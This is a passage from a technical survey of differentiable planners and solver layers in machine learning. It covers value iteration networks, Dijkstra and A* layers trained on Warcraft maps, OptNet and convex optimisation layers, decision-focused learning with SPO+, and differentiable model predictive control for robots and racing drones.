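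QMDP-Net, the combined filter and planner of Karkus, Hsu and Lee, plans with a value iteration network. It computes Q as if the state were known and averages it over the belief b:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the next move, so the planner assigns no value to going somewhere just to gather information.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, run value iteration on pairs of states as well. Their network, VI²N, proceeds as follows:

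1. It computes the ordinary value V(s) of each state.
2. It checks for each pair of states whether the robot's sensors would tell them apart.
3. Pairs that the sensors can distinguish start with the average of their two values, and all other pairs start with the lowest possible reward.
4. Value iteration then runs on the pairs, using the same action for both states.
5. The network weights each pair's Q by the belief in both of its states and picks the action with the highest total.

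A pair of states that look alike gains value only when some sequence of moves leads to a pair that look different. The planner therefore steers the robot toward places where it can find out which of the two states it is in.

In one test, the robot knew its own position on a 10×10 grid but not which of several marked places was the real goal. The wrong places carried a large penalty, and a landmark elsewhere revealed the right one. With four candidates, VI²N succeeded in 95% of trials and QMDP-Net in 51%. Across the conditions, VI²N visited the landmark 96% of the time and QMDP-Net 34%. When moves sometimes failed, the scores were 91% and 30%. On a 20×20 grid with four candidates, VI²N fell to 79% and QMDP-Net to 27%.

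In another test, the robot knew the goal but not its own position. When obstacles were scattered randomly, the robot could locate itself in a few steps, and the two networks performed almost equally. In maps made of four copies of the same room, VI²N succeeded in 65% to 76% of trials and QMDP-Net in 41% to 61%, depending on the density of obstacles. A planner that seeks information should have the advantage in these maps, because information matters most when places look alike.

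A table of all pairs of states can be large. A 20×20 map has 400 states, so its table has 160,000 entries. If part of the state is known, the network needs pairs only for the unknown part. With a known position on a 10×10 grid and four possible goals, this reduces the table from 160,000 entries to 1,600.

Chen and colleagues gave both networks the correct sensor model and a perfect belief update, and trained them to imitate an expert. The comparison therefore tests only the planner and does not show how well VI²N works when the belief filter makes mistakes. VI²N also uses the same kernels at every position, as the original 2016 network did, although the researchers expect later improvements to value iteration networks to apply to it too.

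## Path search and optimisation solvers as layers

A value iteration network has to learn how values spread across a map. This is unnecessary when the connections between cells are known, because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight for any nonnegative weights. Often, though, the weights are unknown. A solver layer therefore runs an existing solver on numbers computed by the layers before it, such as the weight for crossing each cell, and outputs the solution. Training adjusts the earlier layers so that the solutions match the desired ones.

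### Learning terrain costs from routes

Vlastelica and colleagues demonstrated this on maps from the strategy game Warcraft II. Each image shows a square grid of terrain tiles, and each type of terrain has a fixed cost that is not given to the network. The only label is the lowest-cost path from the top left corner to the bottom right, given as a grid of ones and zeros. A convolutional network turns the image into one cost per tile, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost path for these costs, and the loss counts the tiles where this path differs from the label.

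The backward pass uses an interpolation method. Suppose the predicted path crosses a swamp that the true path avoids. The method lowers the cost of every tile on the true path, raises the cost of all other tiles, and runs Dijkstra's algorithm again. If the new path goes round the swamp, the gradient raises the cost of the swamp tiles and lowers the cost of the tiles on the detour. The network computes all costs from the image, so it has to learn to tell swamp from grass.

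They trained on 10,000 maps of each size. Their baseline was ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, which predicted the path directly. A map often has several equally cheap paths, so the scores give the share of predicted paths with the lowest possible cost:

| Map size | Dijkstra layer, training maps | Dijkstra layer, new maps | ResNet18, training maps | ResNet18, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
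| 12×12 | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| 18×18 | 98.9% | 94.4% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 24×24 | 97.8% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 30×30 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% |

ResNet18 fitted the training maps almost perfectly but failed on new ones. The network with the Dijkstra layer cannot memorise paths in the same way, because it can influence the path only through the tile costs.

The same team trained a network through Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to find the shortest round trip through the capitals of up to 40 countries, given only pictures of their flags. The network learned to place each flag on a globe. Its tours were correct in 96.7% of new cases with 40 countries, while ResNet18 got none right. All the flags came from a fixed set of 100, so the test cases were new combinations of familiar flags.

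### How strong the baseline was

Later researchers got much better results from networks without a solver, at least on small maps. Petersen and colleagues list a ResNet that reproduced 40.2% of the labelled paths on 12×12 maps. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to predict the route step by step. It found a minimum-weight path on 59.7% of 12×12 maps but only 5.1% of 30×30 maps. The Dijkstra layer's advantage on small maps therefore depends heavily on how the baseline is set up, but its advantage on large maps is very large in every comparison.

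When a network predicts a path directly, the predicted tiles may not form a connected route, or the route may be connected but have too high a cost. Konathala and colleagues separated these failures by adding a layer that corrects the prediction so that it always satisfies the rules for a valid path, without trying to minimise its cost. On 30×30 maps, the layer raised the share of valid paths from 6.4% to 100%, but the share of minimum-cost paths rose only from 5.1% to 12.1%. Most of the benefit of a Dijkstra layer must therefore come from minimising the cost, not merely from always producing a connected path.

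The comparison leaves out Dijkstra-based methods because they solve a different version of the task, in which the network learns only tile costs and the solver computes the path. That is a fair reason in a study of constraint layers, but it is also the reason to use the solver when the goal is to find a route.

### Which gradient to use

The Warcraft maps have become a common test for methods that compute a gradient through a discrete solver. On 12×12 maps, Petersen and colleagues compared their relaxation of a whole program with two methods that leave the solver unchanged:

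| Method | Paths identical to the label | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no solver | 40.2% | 1.53% |
| Black-box interpolation | 86.6% | 0.026% |
| Perturbed optimiser | 91.7% | 0.042% |
| Relaxed Bellman-Ford | 88.4% | 0.014% |

The perturbed optimiser reproduced the most paths, but the relaxed program's paths had the lowest average cost. All three methods with a solver came within 0.05% of the best cost, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

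Petersen and colleagues relaxed the Bellman-Ford algorithm rather than Dijkstra's, which is poorly suited to relaxation. Dijkstra's algorithm is fast because it always explores the open tile with the shortest total distance from the start. A relaxed version has to follow every alternative, so it gains no speed, and it blends many orders of exploration, which makes the gradient less accurate. Bellman-Ford updates all tiles in a fixed order, much like value iteration, and leaves fewer choices to relax.

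The table in the perturbed-optimiser paper labels the interpolation method "black-box loss". In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one of the paper's reviewers objected that Vlastelica and colleagues had proposed a way to estimate gradients, not a loss. The scores therefore reflect the choice of loss as well as the gradient estimator, as in the label-ranking tests described earlier.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers use different metrics. *AAC* (2026) trained a network whose paths had the lowest possible cost on 85.3% of 12×12 maps but matched the labelled path on only 17.5%. Exact matching counts a different path as an error even if it has the same cost.

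### Neural A*

A* search speeds up Dijkstra's algorithm when the destination is known. It keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it explores the open cell v with the lowest g(v) + h(v), where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the goal.

Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues (2020), in *Path Planning using Neural A∗ Search*, trained a network through the individual steps of this search. An image network receives the map, the start and the goal, and outputs a guidance cost for every cell, which the search uses for g. The choice of the next cell is the discrete step, so they gave each open cell a softmax weight:

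p(v) = exp(−(g(v) + h(v))/τ) / Σ exp(−(g(u) + h(u))/τ)

The sum runs over all open cells u. In the forward pass, the search explores the cell with the largest weight, as A* would, and a convolution with a three-by-three kernel finds that cell's neighbours. In the backward pass, the gradient goes straight to the weights, as if the choice had been soft.

The loss compares all explored cells with the cells on the correct path. It penalises missing cells on the path and exploring cells off it, so the network learns to assign high costs to places such as dead ends. Backpropagating through the whole search needed more memory than a 16-gigabyte processor had, so the researchers cut most of the connections between steps. The gradient then reaches the guidance cost of each chosen cell directly.

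In the main experiments the obstacles were given, so ordinary A* could always find a shortest path. The aim was to find it with less exploration. The first number in each cell below is the share of problems in which the planner found a shortest path, and the second is the saving in explored cells compared with ordinary A*:

| Maps | Weighted A* (no learning) | A* trained by black-box interpolation | Neural A* |
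|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 32×32 | 68.4% / 35.8% | 62.7% / 42.0% | 87.7% / 40.1% |
| Combined mazes, 64×64 | 35.3% / 52.6% | 31.2% / 52.0% | 63.0% / 55.8% |
| City maps, 64×64 | 55.7% / 37.1% | 54.4% / 40.0% | 73.5% / 37.6% |

The two learned planners used the same network and loss and differed only in the gradient. Yonetani and colleagues conclude that the black-box method loses useful information about the internal steps of the search. Their loss also puts that method at a disadvantage. The method's theory requires the solver's output to minimise a sum of input costs, as a path does, but the loss is computed on the set of explored cells, which does not meet this requirement.

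Neural A* also learned to predict pedestrians' routes from drone images, without being told where people can walk. Its average error on a new video of a familiar place was 16, compared with 152 for the black-box version. At unfamiliar places, the errors were 37 and 134. Both planners sometimes failed where several routes led to the same destination, because they output only one route.

*DAA* (Xu, 2025) added a learned preference for how sharply a path turns, because people often take smooth routes rather than the shortest ones. On 12×12 Warcraft maps, it scored 89.3% and Neural A* scored 81.0%. This score counts a path as a success if it has no more tiles than the optimal path, even if it cuts through a swamp, so these results cannot be compared with the 96.0% of Vlastelica and colleagues. The overlap between predicted and correct paths is better evidence of an improvement, and it rose from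 70.7% to 75.2%. On the drone images, the overlap rose only from 40.1% to 42.1% at familiar places and from 35.5% to 38.8% at new ones.

A road route planner can avoid differentiating the search. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) scores routes on several objectives and proves that, for any positive weighting of them, the best route is one that no other route beats on every objective. The model then only has to learn to rank these routes, and a softmax over them provides the gradient. This works as long as there are few enough of them to compute in advance.

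### Quadratic programs

Path search chooses from a finite set of routes. Many other problems ask for quantities, such as how much to order or how hard to brake. A quadratic program is a common form of such a problem:

minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

The solver looks for the vector z that minimises the quadratic expression subject to the equations and inequalities. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) turned this problem into a network layer that outputs z. Each of Q, q, A, b, G and h can come from earlier layers or be among the layer's own weights.

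As a one-variable example, suppose a shop orders z units of a product. It forecasts a demand of x units and has room for h. Its loss is ½(z − x)², which grows with both shortages and leftovers. Dropping the part that does not depend on z leaves the quadratic program

minimise ½z² − xz, subject to z ≤ h

The solution is simply the smaller of x and h. To get the same result by the general method, we attach a multiplier μ ≥ 0 to the constraint, which measures how strongly the constraint pushes the solution down. At the optimum,

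z − x + μ = 0

μ(z − h) = 0

Together with z ≤ h and μ ≥ 0, these equations form the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. The first equation balances the marginal gain from a larger order against the constraint's multiplier μ. The second means that μ is zero when z is below h.

With a forecast of x = 3 and room for h = 2, the order is z = 2 and the multiplier is μ = 1. We now change x and h slightly and require both equations to hold afterwards:

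dz − dx + dμ = 0

(z − h) dμ + μ (dz − dh) = 0

Here z − h is zero and μ is 1, so the second equation gives dz = dh. One more unit of space raises the order by one unit, and a small change in the forecast does not change it.

If the shop has room for 5 units, then z = 3, μ = 0 and z − h = −2. The second equation gives dμ = 0 and the first gives dz = dx, so the order changes by the same amount as the forecast. With room for exactly 3 units, μ and z − h are both zero, the second equation becomes 0 = 0, and dz has no unique value. At that point the derivative of the order with respect to the forecast jumps from 1 to 0.

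The general case has the same structure, with a second set of multipliers ν for the equations Az = b:

Q dz + Gᵀ dμ + Aᵀ dν = −(dQ z + dq + dGᵀ μ + dAᵀ ν)

D(μ)G dz + D(Gz − h) dμ = D(μ)(dh − dG z)

A dz = db − dA z

D(·) places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. Solving this linear system for dz, dμ and dν is an instance of implicit differentiation. As before, backpropagation requires solving only one such system, with the gradient of the loss on the right-hand side. Amos and Kolter proved that the derivative exists for almost all inputs if Q is positive definite, meaning that the objective curves upwards in every direction, and if no equation in Az = b is redundant.

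### Cost and trainability

Solving the quadratic program takes far more computation than an ordinary layer, because the work grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, compared with the square for a fully connected layer. In 2017, Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables, and much lower for real-time use.

The backward pass, however, takes almost no extra time. Their solver repeatedly factorises essentially the same matrix as in the linear system above, and the backward pass reuses the last factorisation. The solver can also handle many small problems at once on a graphics processor. It solved 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints each in 0.18 seconds, while Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor.

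The layer was not easy to train, even though its gradient could be computed. Amos and Kolter tested it on removing noise from signals that consist of flat stretches with occasional jumps. The standard method, total variation denoising, finds a signal that stays close to the measurements but changes rarely, by penalising differences between neighbouring values. A matrix specifies which differences to take.

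| Method | Error on new signals |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 29.8 |
| Solver layer, random starting matrix | 53.3 |
| Total variation denoising | 16.5 |
| Solver layer, starting from the total variation matrix | 14.4 |

When started from random weights, the solver layer did worse than the network without a solver, on both training and new signals. The learned matrix resembled the standard one but smoothed too much. Starting from the known method and refining it reduced the error by 12%. One difficulty is that many settings of the weights describe the same problem. For example, doubling a row of G and the matching entry of h leaves the problem unchanged.

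The result also shows that a generic solver layer assumes little. A quadratic program with free matrices can express a very wide range of functions, including the ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most of the prior knowledge comes from the problem the designer writes down.

### General convex layers

A quadratic program with positive definite Q is a convex problem, and in any convex problem every local minimum is also the overall minimum. Engineers have long written convex problems in modelling languages close to ordinary mathematics, which translate them into a standard form for a solver. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues made such a language differentiable in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019). Earlier software for optimisation layers had required users to do the translation by hand.

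Their layer has three stages:

1. A linear map turns the parameters into the data of a cone program, a standard form that covers convex problems in general.
2. A solver finds the solution.
3. Another linear map converts this solution back into the user's variables.

The first and last stages are easy to differentiate, and implicit differentiation handles the solver, which can be any solver for cone programs. The software translates the problem fully only the first time. After that, new parameter values need only a multiplication by a sparse (mostly zero) matrix. For quadratic programs, the running time was competitive with that of Amos and Kolter's specialised solver.

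To guarantee that the maps are linear, the language restricts how parameters may appear. For example, a user may not multiply two parameters, but can constrain a new variable to equal one of them and multiply that variable by the other. The method also assumes a single best solution. Where the derivative does not exist, the software uses the least-squares solution of the linear system instead, a heuristic with no guarantee.

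### When the solution does not respond

Once the storeroom is full, the shop's order no longer changes with the forecast. The correct gradient is then zero, so the layers that made the forecast learn nothing from this example. That is reasonable if the order is right. But if the shop ordered too much because its forecast of 3 should have been 1, those layers need a nonzero gradient to correct the forecast, and the solver layer does not provide one.

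Linear programs, whose objective has no quadratic part, have this problem almost everywhere. Take again the two routes that cost 3 and 4, and let x be the share of traffic on the first. The cost is 3x + 4(1 − x), and the best x stays at 1 under any small change in the costs. A quadratic term makes the solution move:

minimise 3x + 4(1 − x) + ε(x² + (1 − x)²)

The solution is x = ½ + 1/(4ε), capped at 1. With ε = 1, x is 0.75, and raising the first cost by 0.1 lowers x by 0.025. With ε = 0.005, x is 1, and it responds to changes in the costs only when the two costs differ by less than 0.01. As with the temperature of a softmax, a larger ε gives a more useful gradient but makes the problem a less accurate version of the original.

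*DePICT* (2026) uses this device with ε = 0.005 on 12×12 Warcraft maps to measure how sensitive the best route is to the image. The paper does not claim that the discrete search itself becomes differentiable. A term this small mainly affects routes with equal or nearly equal costs, which are common on these maps.

Konathala and colleagues ran into a related problem in their constraint layer. Suppose a network gives a shape a score of 0.3 for yellow, 0.5 for red and 0.2 for blue, but a rule requires yellow. The layer moves yellow and red to about 0.4 each, with yellow slightly higher. Both outputs are the average of the two original scores, so raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount does not change them. A loss that favours more yellow and less red therefore has no effect on the network.

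To fix this, they add a penalty for the distance between the layer's input and its output. The penalty's gradient raises the yellow score and lowers the red one, so the network learns to satisfy the rule without correction. In the Warcraft test, the penalty raised the share of optimal paths by about one percentage point on both map sizes. On the large maps, this gain is no more than the variation between training runs.

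### Predict, then optimise

Outside robotics, the main use of solver layers is to connect forecasts with decisions. A delivery company forecasts travel times and then plans routes, and a power company forecasts demand and then schedules its generators. The usual practice is to train the forecasting model for accuracy and then pass its forecasts to an optimiser. Predict-then-optimise, also called decision-focused learning, instead trains the model on the quality of the resulting decisions.

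Let c be the true costs, ĉ the forecast, and w*(ĉ) the decision that looks best under the forecast. The regret is the extra cost of having relied on the forecast:

regret = cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c)

*IGT-OMD* (2026) applies this measure to the Warcraft maps. Dijkstra's algorithm picks a path using the predicted costs, and the score is that path's true cost minus the true cost of the best path.

Accuracy and regret can rank forecasts in opposite orders. If the true costs of two routes are 3 and 4, a forecast of 5 and 6 is wrong by 2 on each but leads to the right route, so its regret is zero. A forecast of 3.6 and 3.5 is much more accurate but leads to the wrong one, with a regret of 1.

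Regret itself is useless for gradient descent, because it is flat until the decision changes and then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a substitute in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017). It is called SPO+, and it follows from regret in two steps. First, write ŵ for w*(ĉ), and add and subtract 2ĉᵀŵ:

regret = (c − 2ĉ)ᵀŵ + 2ĉᵀŵ − cᵀw*(c)

The first term cannot exceed its maximum over all allowed decisions w. The second cannot exceed 2ĉᵀw*(c), because ŵ is the cheapest decision under the forecast. Replacing both terms by these limits gives

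SPO+ = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − cᵀw*(c)

SPO+ is never smaller than the regret. It is also convex in ĉ, so it has no local minima in which a forecast could get stuck. One valid gradient (a subgradient, since the function has kinks) is

2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c))

Computing it takes one solver call per training step, because w*(c) can be computed once for each example and reused. For the forecast of 3.6 and 3.5, the solver receives the costs 4.2 and 3.0 and picks the second route. The gradient is (2, −2), so training lowers the forecast for the first route and raises it for the second.

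With two routes, the SPO+ loss is the true cost difference minus twice the forecast difference, or zero if that is negative. In the example, the loss is 1.2 for the forecast of 3.6 and 3.5 and zero for 5 and 6. The forecast of 3.4 and 3.6 leads to the right choice, but its loss is 0.6 because SPO+, unlike regret, also penalises correct choices made by too small a margin.

SPO+ needs the true costs for every training example, which forecasters usually have once the day is over. The interpolation method needs only a loss on the decision, so it can learn from good routes alone, as in the Warcraft experiments.

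### When training on the decision helps

An exactly correct forecast leads to the best decision however it was learned, so training on the decision can help only when the forecast has errors, by influencing where they occur. Elmachtoub and Grigas tested this on simulated shortest-path problems with a linear forecasting model. When the true relationship was also linear, ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+, a loss based on the decision. As the relationship became more curved and the linear model could no longer fit it, SPO+ did better.

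Training on the decision can even work worse than ordinary forecasting. Hu, Kallus and Mao showed in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2020) that ordinary forecasting reduces regret faster as data accumulate when costs are linear and the forecasting model can represent the true relationship. Forecasting uses all the information in the observed costs, whereas the decision depends only on which option had the lowest cost. A company with a flexible model and plenty of data may gain nothing from putting its optimiser into the training loop.

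On the Warcraft maps, however, the network of Vlastelica and colleagues, trained only on paths, reached 96.0%, while *AAC* reached its 85.3% with a network trained on the true tile costs. This comparison is rough, since the two used different training procedures and the gap cannot be attributed to the training signal alone.

The solver also adds to training time because it runs on every example in every pass through the data. Dijkstra's algorithm adds little, and all the smaller models of Vlastelica and colleagues trained in under two hours. On their larger round-trip problems, the solver took up most of the training time.

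*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma et al., 2023) reports a field test of the method in an Indian health programme that sends mothers automated voice messages. Participants gradually stop listening, and health workers can telephone only a few of them each week to encourage them. The six-week study of 9,000 participants compared a model trained on the quality of the resulting call schedule with one trained for accuracy. Participants in the decision-trained model's group lost significantly less interest than a group without calls, while those in the accuracy-trained model's group did not. A significant effect in only one group does not by itself prove that its model is better, but the study provides evidence from real decisions, which simulated benchmarks cannot.

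## Robot systems built from several differentiable algorithms

A robot that drives through a building uses several modules. One interprets the camera image, another estimates the robot's position, a planner chooses a route, and a controller steers around obstacles missing from the map. Engineers usually build these modules separately, so in use each one receives inputs with errors that were absent from its training data.

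If every module is differentiable, the output of one can feed the next, and a single loss can train the whole chain. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chain assigns to an expert's action. Backpropagation carries the error from the action back to the layers that process the camera images. This works only if the modules exchange quantities that change smoothly. For example, a filter can pass on its whole belief, which is its probability for each position. If it passed on only the most likely position, a small change in the belief would change nothing downstream, and no gradient would flow back.

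### A filter that feeds a planner

*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) joins a histogram filter to a value iteration network. The filter's belief weights the planner's Q values, as described earlier. The network learns models of the robot's motion and sensors, and the rewards to plan with. It computes the sensor model and the rewards from a map, so it can work in a building it was not trained in. Training uses an expert's actions and observations, but not the robot's true position.

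In the main test, a robot on a grid had a map but did not know where it was, and it could sense only whether the four neighbouring cells were blocked. The researchers trained on 10,000 random layouts with five demonstrations each and tested on 500 new ones. The expert was QMDP, the same planning method, with the true models. The table gives success rates:

| Task | QMDP, true models | QMDP-Net | LSTM instead of the filter | Convolutional network and LSTM |
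|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 10×10 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Grid, 30×30 | 97.6% | 98.6% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Maze, 29×29 | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| Grasping by touch | 98.3% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| One grid for training and testing | 98.8% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 98.4% |

In the last row, where the layout never changes, the general-purpose networks do as well as QMDP-Net because they can learn which way to go in that one building. They can't rely on this in new layouts, where they fall further behind QMDP-Net as the map gets larger.

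As in the 2018 navigation work, the network outperformed its teacher only because the researchers had removed the failed demonstrations from the training data.

A trained QMDP-Net can also handle larger maps if it runs more planning iterations. Karkus and colleagues trained it on 30×30 grids with 90 iterations, then tested it on a 100×101 laser-scanned map of a research lab. It succeeded in 40.8% of trials with 90 iterations, 83.4% with 180 and 94.4% with 450. On a smaller scanned map, however, success fell from 96.0% with 180 iterations to 91.4% with 450. More iterations bring ordinary value iteration closer to the best plan, but the learned model was partly fitted to the number of iterations used in training.

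### A map that nobody labelled

QMDP-Net needs a floor plan. Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, built a robot that draws its own map as it moves. A convolutional network turns each camera image into an estimate f′ of the surroundings seen from above, with a confidence c′ for every cell. The system shifts the old map f to match the robot's movement and blends the two:

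f ← (f·c + f′·c′)/(c + c′), c ← c + c′

If the old estimate for a map cell is 0.2 with confidence 1 and the new one is 0.8 with confidence 3, the updated estimate is 0.65 with confidence 4. A value iteration network then plans on this map, first at a coarse scale and then at finer ones. With three halvings of the resolution and ten iterations at each scale, it can reach goals 80 steps away in 30 iterations.

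The mapping network learns without map labels, using only the gradient from the planner, which learns to copy shortest paths. Gupta and colleagues later trained a simple readout on the map and could recover the free space around the robot, including some behind doorways that was barely visible to the camera.

They tested the system in scans of a real building that was not in the training set. The table shows how often the robot got within three steps of a given point in at most 199 steps. The last two rows cover only 1,000 of the 4,000 test problems.

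| Method | Colour images | Depth images |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.5% | 88.5% |
| Learned mapping and planning | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Conventional mapping and planning | 17.7% | 90.7% |
| Learned, with six more training buildings | 89.7% | 94.6% |

With a depth camera, which measures distances directly, the conventional system did slightly better than the learned one that had the same few training buildings, and it took shorter routes. With colour images, the conventional system failed because it could not reconstruct blank walls and mistook stray points for obstacles. The learned mapper therefore helped most where geometry alone was unreliable.

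Gupta and colleagues also ran the network on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, without further training. It succeeded in 68% of 50 runs over ten routes. Ten of the 16 failures were collisions, scrapes or trips over rods on the floor. In simulation the robot had always known exactly how far it had moved, which no real robot does. The researchers call this assumption a central limitation, and QMDP-Net's filter addresses it.

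### Two puddle problems

In a 2019 paper on Differentiable Algorithm Networks, Karkus and colleagues asked what happens when an algorithm in such a chain is too simple for its task. In one of their two small examples, the puddle robot described earlier, the four-step planner found the safe route only after joint training taught it a false model with two-cell moves.

In the other example, the planner has enough steps but ignores uncertainty. The robot starts in cell A and has to move right to cell B before moving down, because there is a puddle below A. Each move fails with probability 0.4, leaving the robot where it is, and the robot cannot observe its position. To save computation, the planner treats the most likely position as certain. After one attempt to move right, the belief is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, so the planner sends the robot down, although it may still be above the puddle.

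The best strategy is to move right several times before going down. Joint training found it by raising the failure probability in the filter's motion model above one half. If the learned value is 0.75, the belief in A is 0.75 after one move, 0.56 after two and 0.42 after three, so the robot moves right three times before it turns down. By then, the real chance that it is still in A is 0.4³, or about 6%. The error in the filter's motion model makes an overconfident planner behave carefully. Particle filters that exaggerate motion noise benefit in a similar way.

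### Four navigation tasks

Karkus and colleagues then built a full navigation system in a simulator. Each environment was a random 19×19 maze with textured walls and household furniture, and the robot had to reach a point marked on a floor plan. There were four versions of the task:

- **A:** The robot knows its position and has a complete map.
- **B:** The position is unknown, and a perfect sensor reports whether each of three cells ahead is blocked.
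- **C:** Camera images replace the sensor.
- **D:** The map also leaves out the furniture.

The system for task D had a convolutional network for vision, a histogram filter, a value iteration planner and an LSTM as local controller. The easier tasks needed fewer modules. For separate training, the researchers fitted each model to labelled data. For joint training, they used demonstrations by an expert planner with full knowledge of the environment. Both kinds of training drew on 10,000 environments. These are the success rates in 500 new ones:

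| Task and system | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| A, enough planning steps | 100% | 100% |
| A, only 25 planning steps | 59.0% | 97.8% |
| A, motion model that ignores walls | 34.2% | 100% |
| A, both simplifications | 33.2% | 95.0% |
| B, filter and planner | 63.8% | 99.6% |
| C, vision, filter and planner | 61.8% | 98.8% |
| D, all four modules | 66.0% | 99.4% |

Joint training made no difference in task A when the algorithm was adequate and the model could be exact. It helped by compensating for simplifications. With 25 steps, the jointly trained model again exaggerated the length of each move. With a motion model that ignores walls, separate training led to collisions in 65.8% of trials, whereas joint training inflated the collision penalty until the planner stayed away from walls. With both simplifications, the jointly trained model merged a turn and the following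 move into one action.

In task B, the planner ignores future uncertainty, like the one in QMDP-Net. The separately trained system often stood still or oscillated, as if waiting carried no penalty. Joint training led to a high penalty for standing still. An almost exact planner for uncertain positions solved every trial without such workarounds, but it sometimes needed more than five minutes.

After a basic search over settings, general-purpose networks trained on the same data reached 92.6% on task A and 22% to 38% on the others.

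Task D also shows which modules had to train together:

| Modules trained jointly | Success | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| None, but the robot adds obstacles to its map and replans | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Filter and planner | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Filter, planner and controller | 98.6% | 4.0% |
| All four | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| All four, with no fixed meaning for the vision output | 99.8% | 0.8% |

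Training the filter and planner together produced most of the gain. Including vision mainly removed collisions. In the last row, the vision network could output any 16 numbers instead of three blocked-or-free values. That row's lead over the one above is two trials in 500. In task C, the same change shortened the average journey from 36.3 to 34.4 steps, probably because an image contains more information about the robot's position than three cells do.

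The simulator made the task easier for these systems because the robot's moves never slipped. The systems were still hard to train. Karkus and colleagues trained the vision network on its own before joining it to the rest, and they raised the difficulty of the tasks in stages. They expect larger systems to be even harder to optimise.

### Model predictive control as a layer

Grids suit route planning, but a drone or a car needs continuous commands many times a second. Model predictive control (MPC) computes them by solving a small optimisation problem at every moment:

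minimise Σ C(xₜ, uₜ), subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and limits on uₜ

Here x is the state, u the control, f a model of the dynamics and C the cost. The sum runs over a short horizon. The controller applies the first control, measures the new state and solves the problem again. Choosing a cost that produces good behaviour is often the hardest part for engineers.

Suppose a controller with a one-step horizon moves a cart that is x = 4 metres from its target. A control u moves the cart by u metres, and the cost is θ(x + u)² + u². The best control is −θx/(1 + θ), which is −2 for θ = 1. If an expert would have chosen −3, the squared error has a gradient of −2 with respect to θ, so training raises θ. The error is zero at θ = 3.

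Real dynamics are nonlinear, so the solver works in rounds. In each round it approximates the cost as quadratic and the dynamics as linear, solves that easier problem exactly, and repeats from the new solution. In *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, Amos, Jimenez and colleagues (2018) used implicit differentiation at the point where further rounds no longer change the solution. Computing the gradient then requires solving the easier problem only once more, with the gradient of the loss replacing part of the cost and any control at its limit held fixed. The gradient is usually wrong if the solver hasn't converged, and the solver often fails to converge when a neural network represents the dynamics.

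They tested the method by imitating an expert controller on two standard problems, a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. In nearly every case, it needed far less data than an LSTM. The MPC layer already contained the form of the physical equations and had to learn only quantities such as mass and length.

In a harder test, the expert's pendulum was subject to friction and a wind force that the learner's equations could not represent. Fitting the equations through the controller imitated the expert better than fitting them to recorded movements, but predicted the next state slightly less accurately. In a simple linear problem, joint training recovered the true dynamics in only four of eight runs, and the others got stuck with a model far from the truth.

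Control limits make gradients vanish and jump, just as the shop's full storeroom does. Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, soften the limits by replacing the condition μ(h − z) = 0 with μ(h − z) = κ, where κ is a small positive number. For the shop with a forecast of 3 and room for 2, κ = 0.1 gives an order of 1.91. The gradient of the order with respect to the forecast is then about 0.08, where the exact gradient was zero. In their small test, gradient descent stalled with hard limits, but once κ was large enough it found the best cost weight from two distant starting points.

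### Racing drones and a race car

*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023), from a group in Zurich, puts an MPC layer at the end of a network that steers a racing drone through gates. The network takes the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates as input, and it outputs the weights of the MPC's cost function. The physical model of the drone stays fixed. The network learns by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for progress towards the next gate. A separate network, the critic, estimates long-term reward during training.

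On a real track, the drone flew at up to 21 metres per second. The MPC layer made no difference to speed, with laps taking 5.40 seconds, compared with 5.39 for a plain network. The success rates were 87.5% and 85.7%, which suggests only a handful of flights each. The layer helped in simulated conditions outside the training data. In a gust that pushed with 1.5 times the drone's weight, the controller with the MPC layer succeeded in 83% of trials, the plain network in 6.5%, and a conventional MPC that followed a precomputed path in none. The controller with the MPC layer also coped better with changes in mass and inertia. However, the plain network was not trained with gusts, and such training is a common way to make these networks robust.

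The extra robustness required much more computation. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 21 minutes. Each command took 13.5 milliseconds, which fit within the 20 available only because the MPC looked just two steps ahead. Five steps would have taken 37.5 milliseconds. With so short a horizon, the learned cost has to account for everything that happens later. Romero and colleagues found evidence of this in a hovering task, where a linear function of the critic's slopes and curvatures accurately predicted the learned cost.

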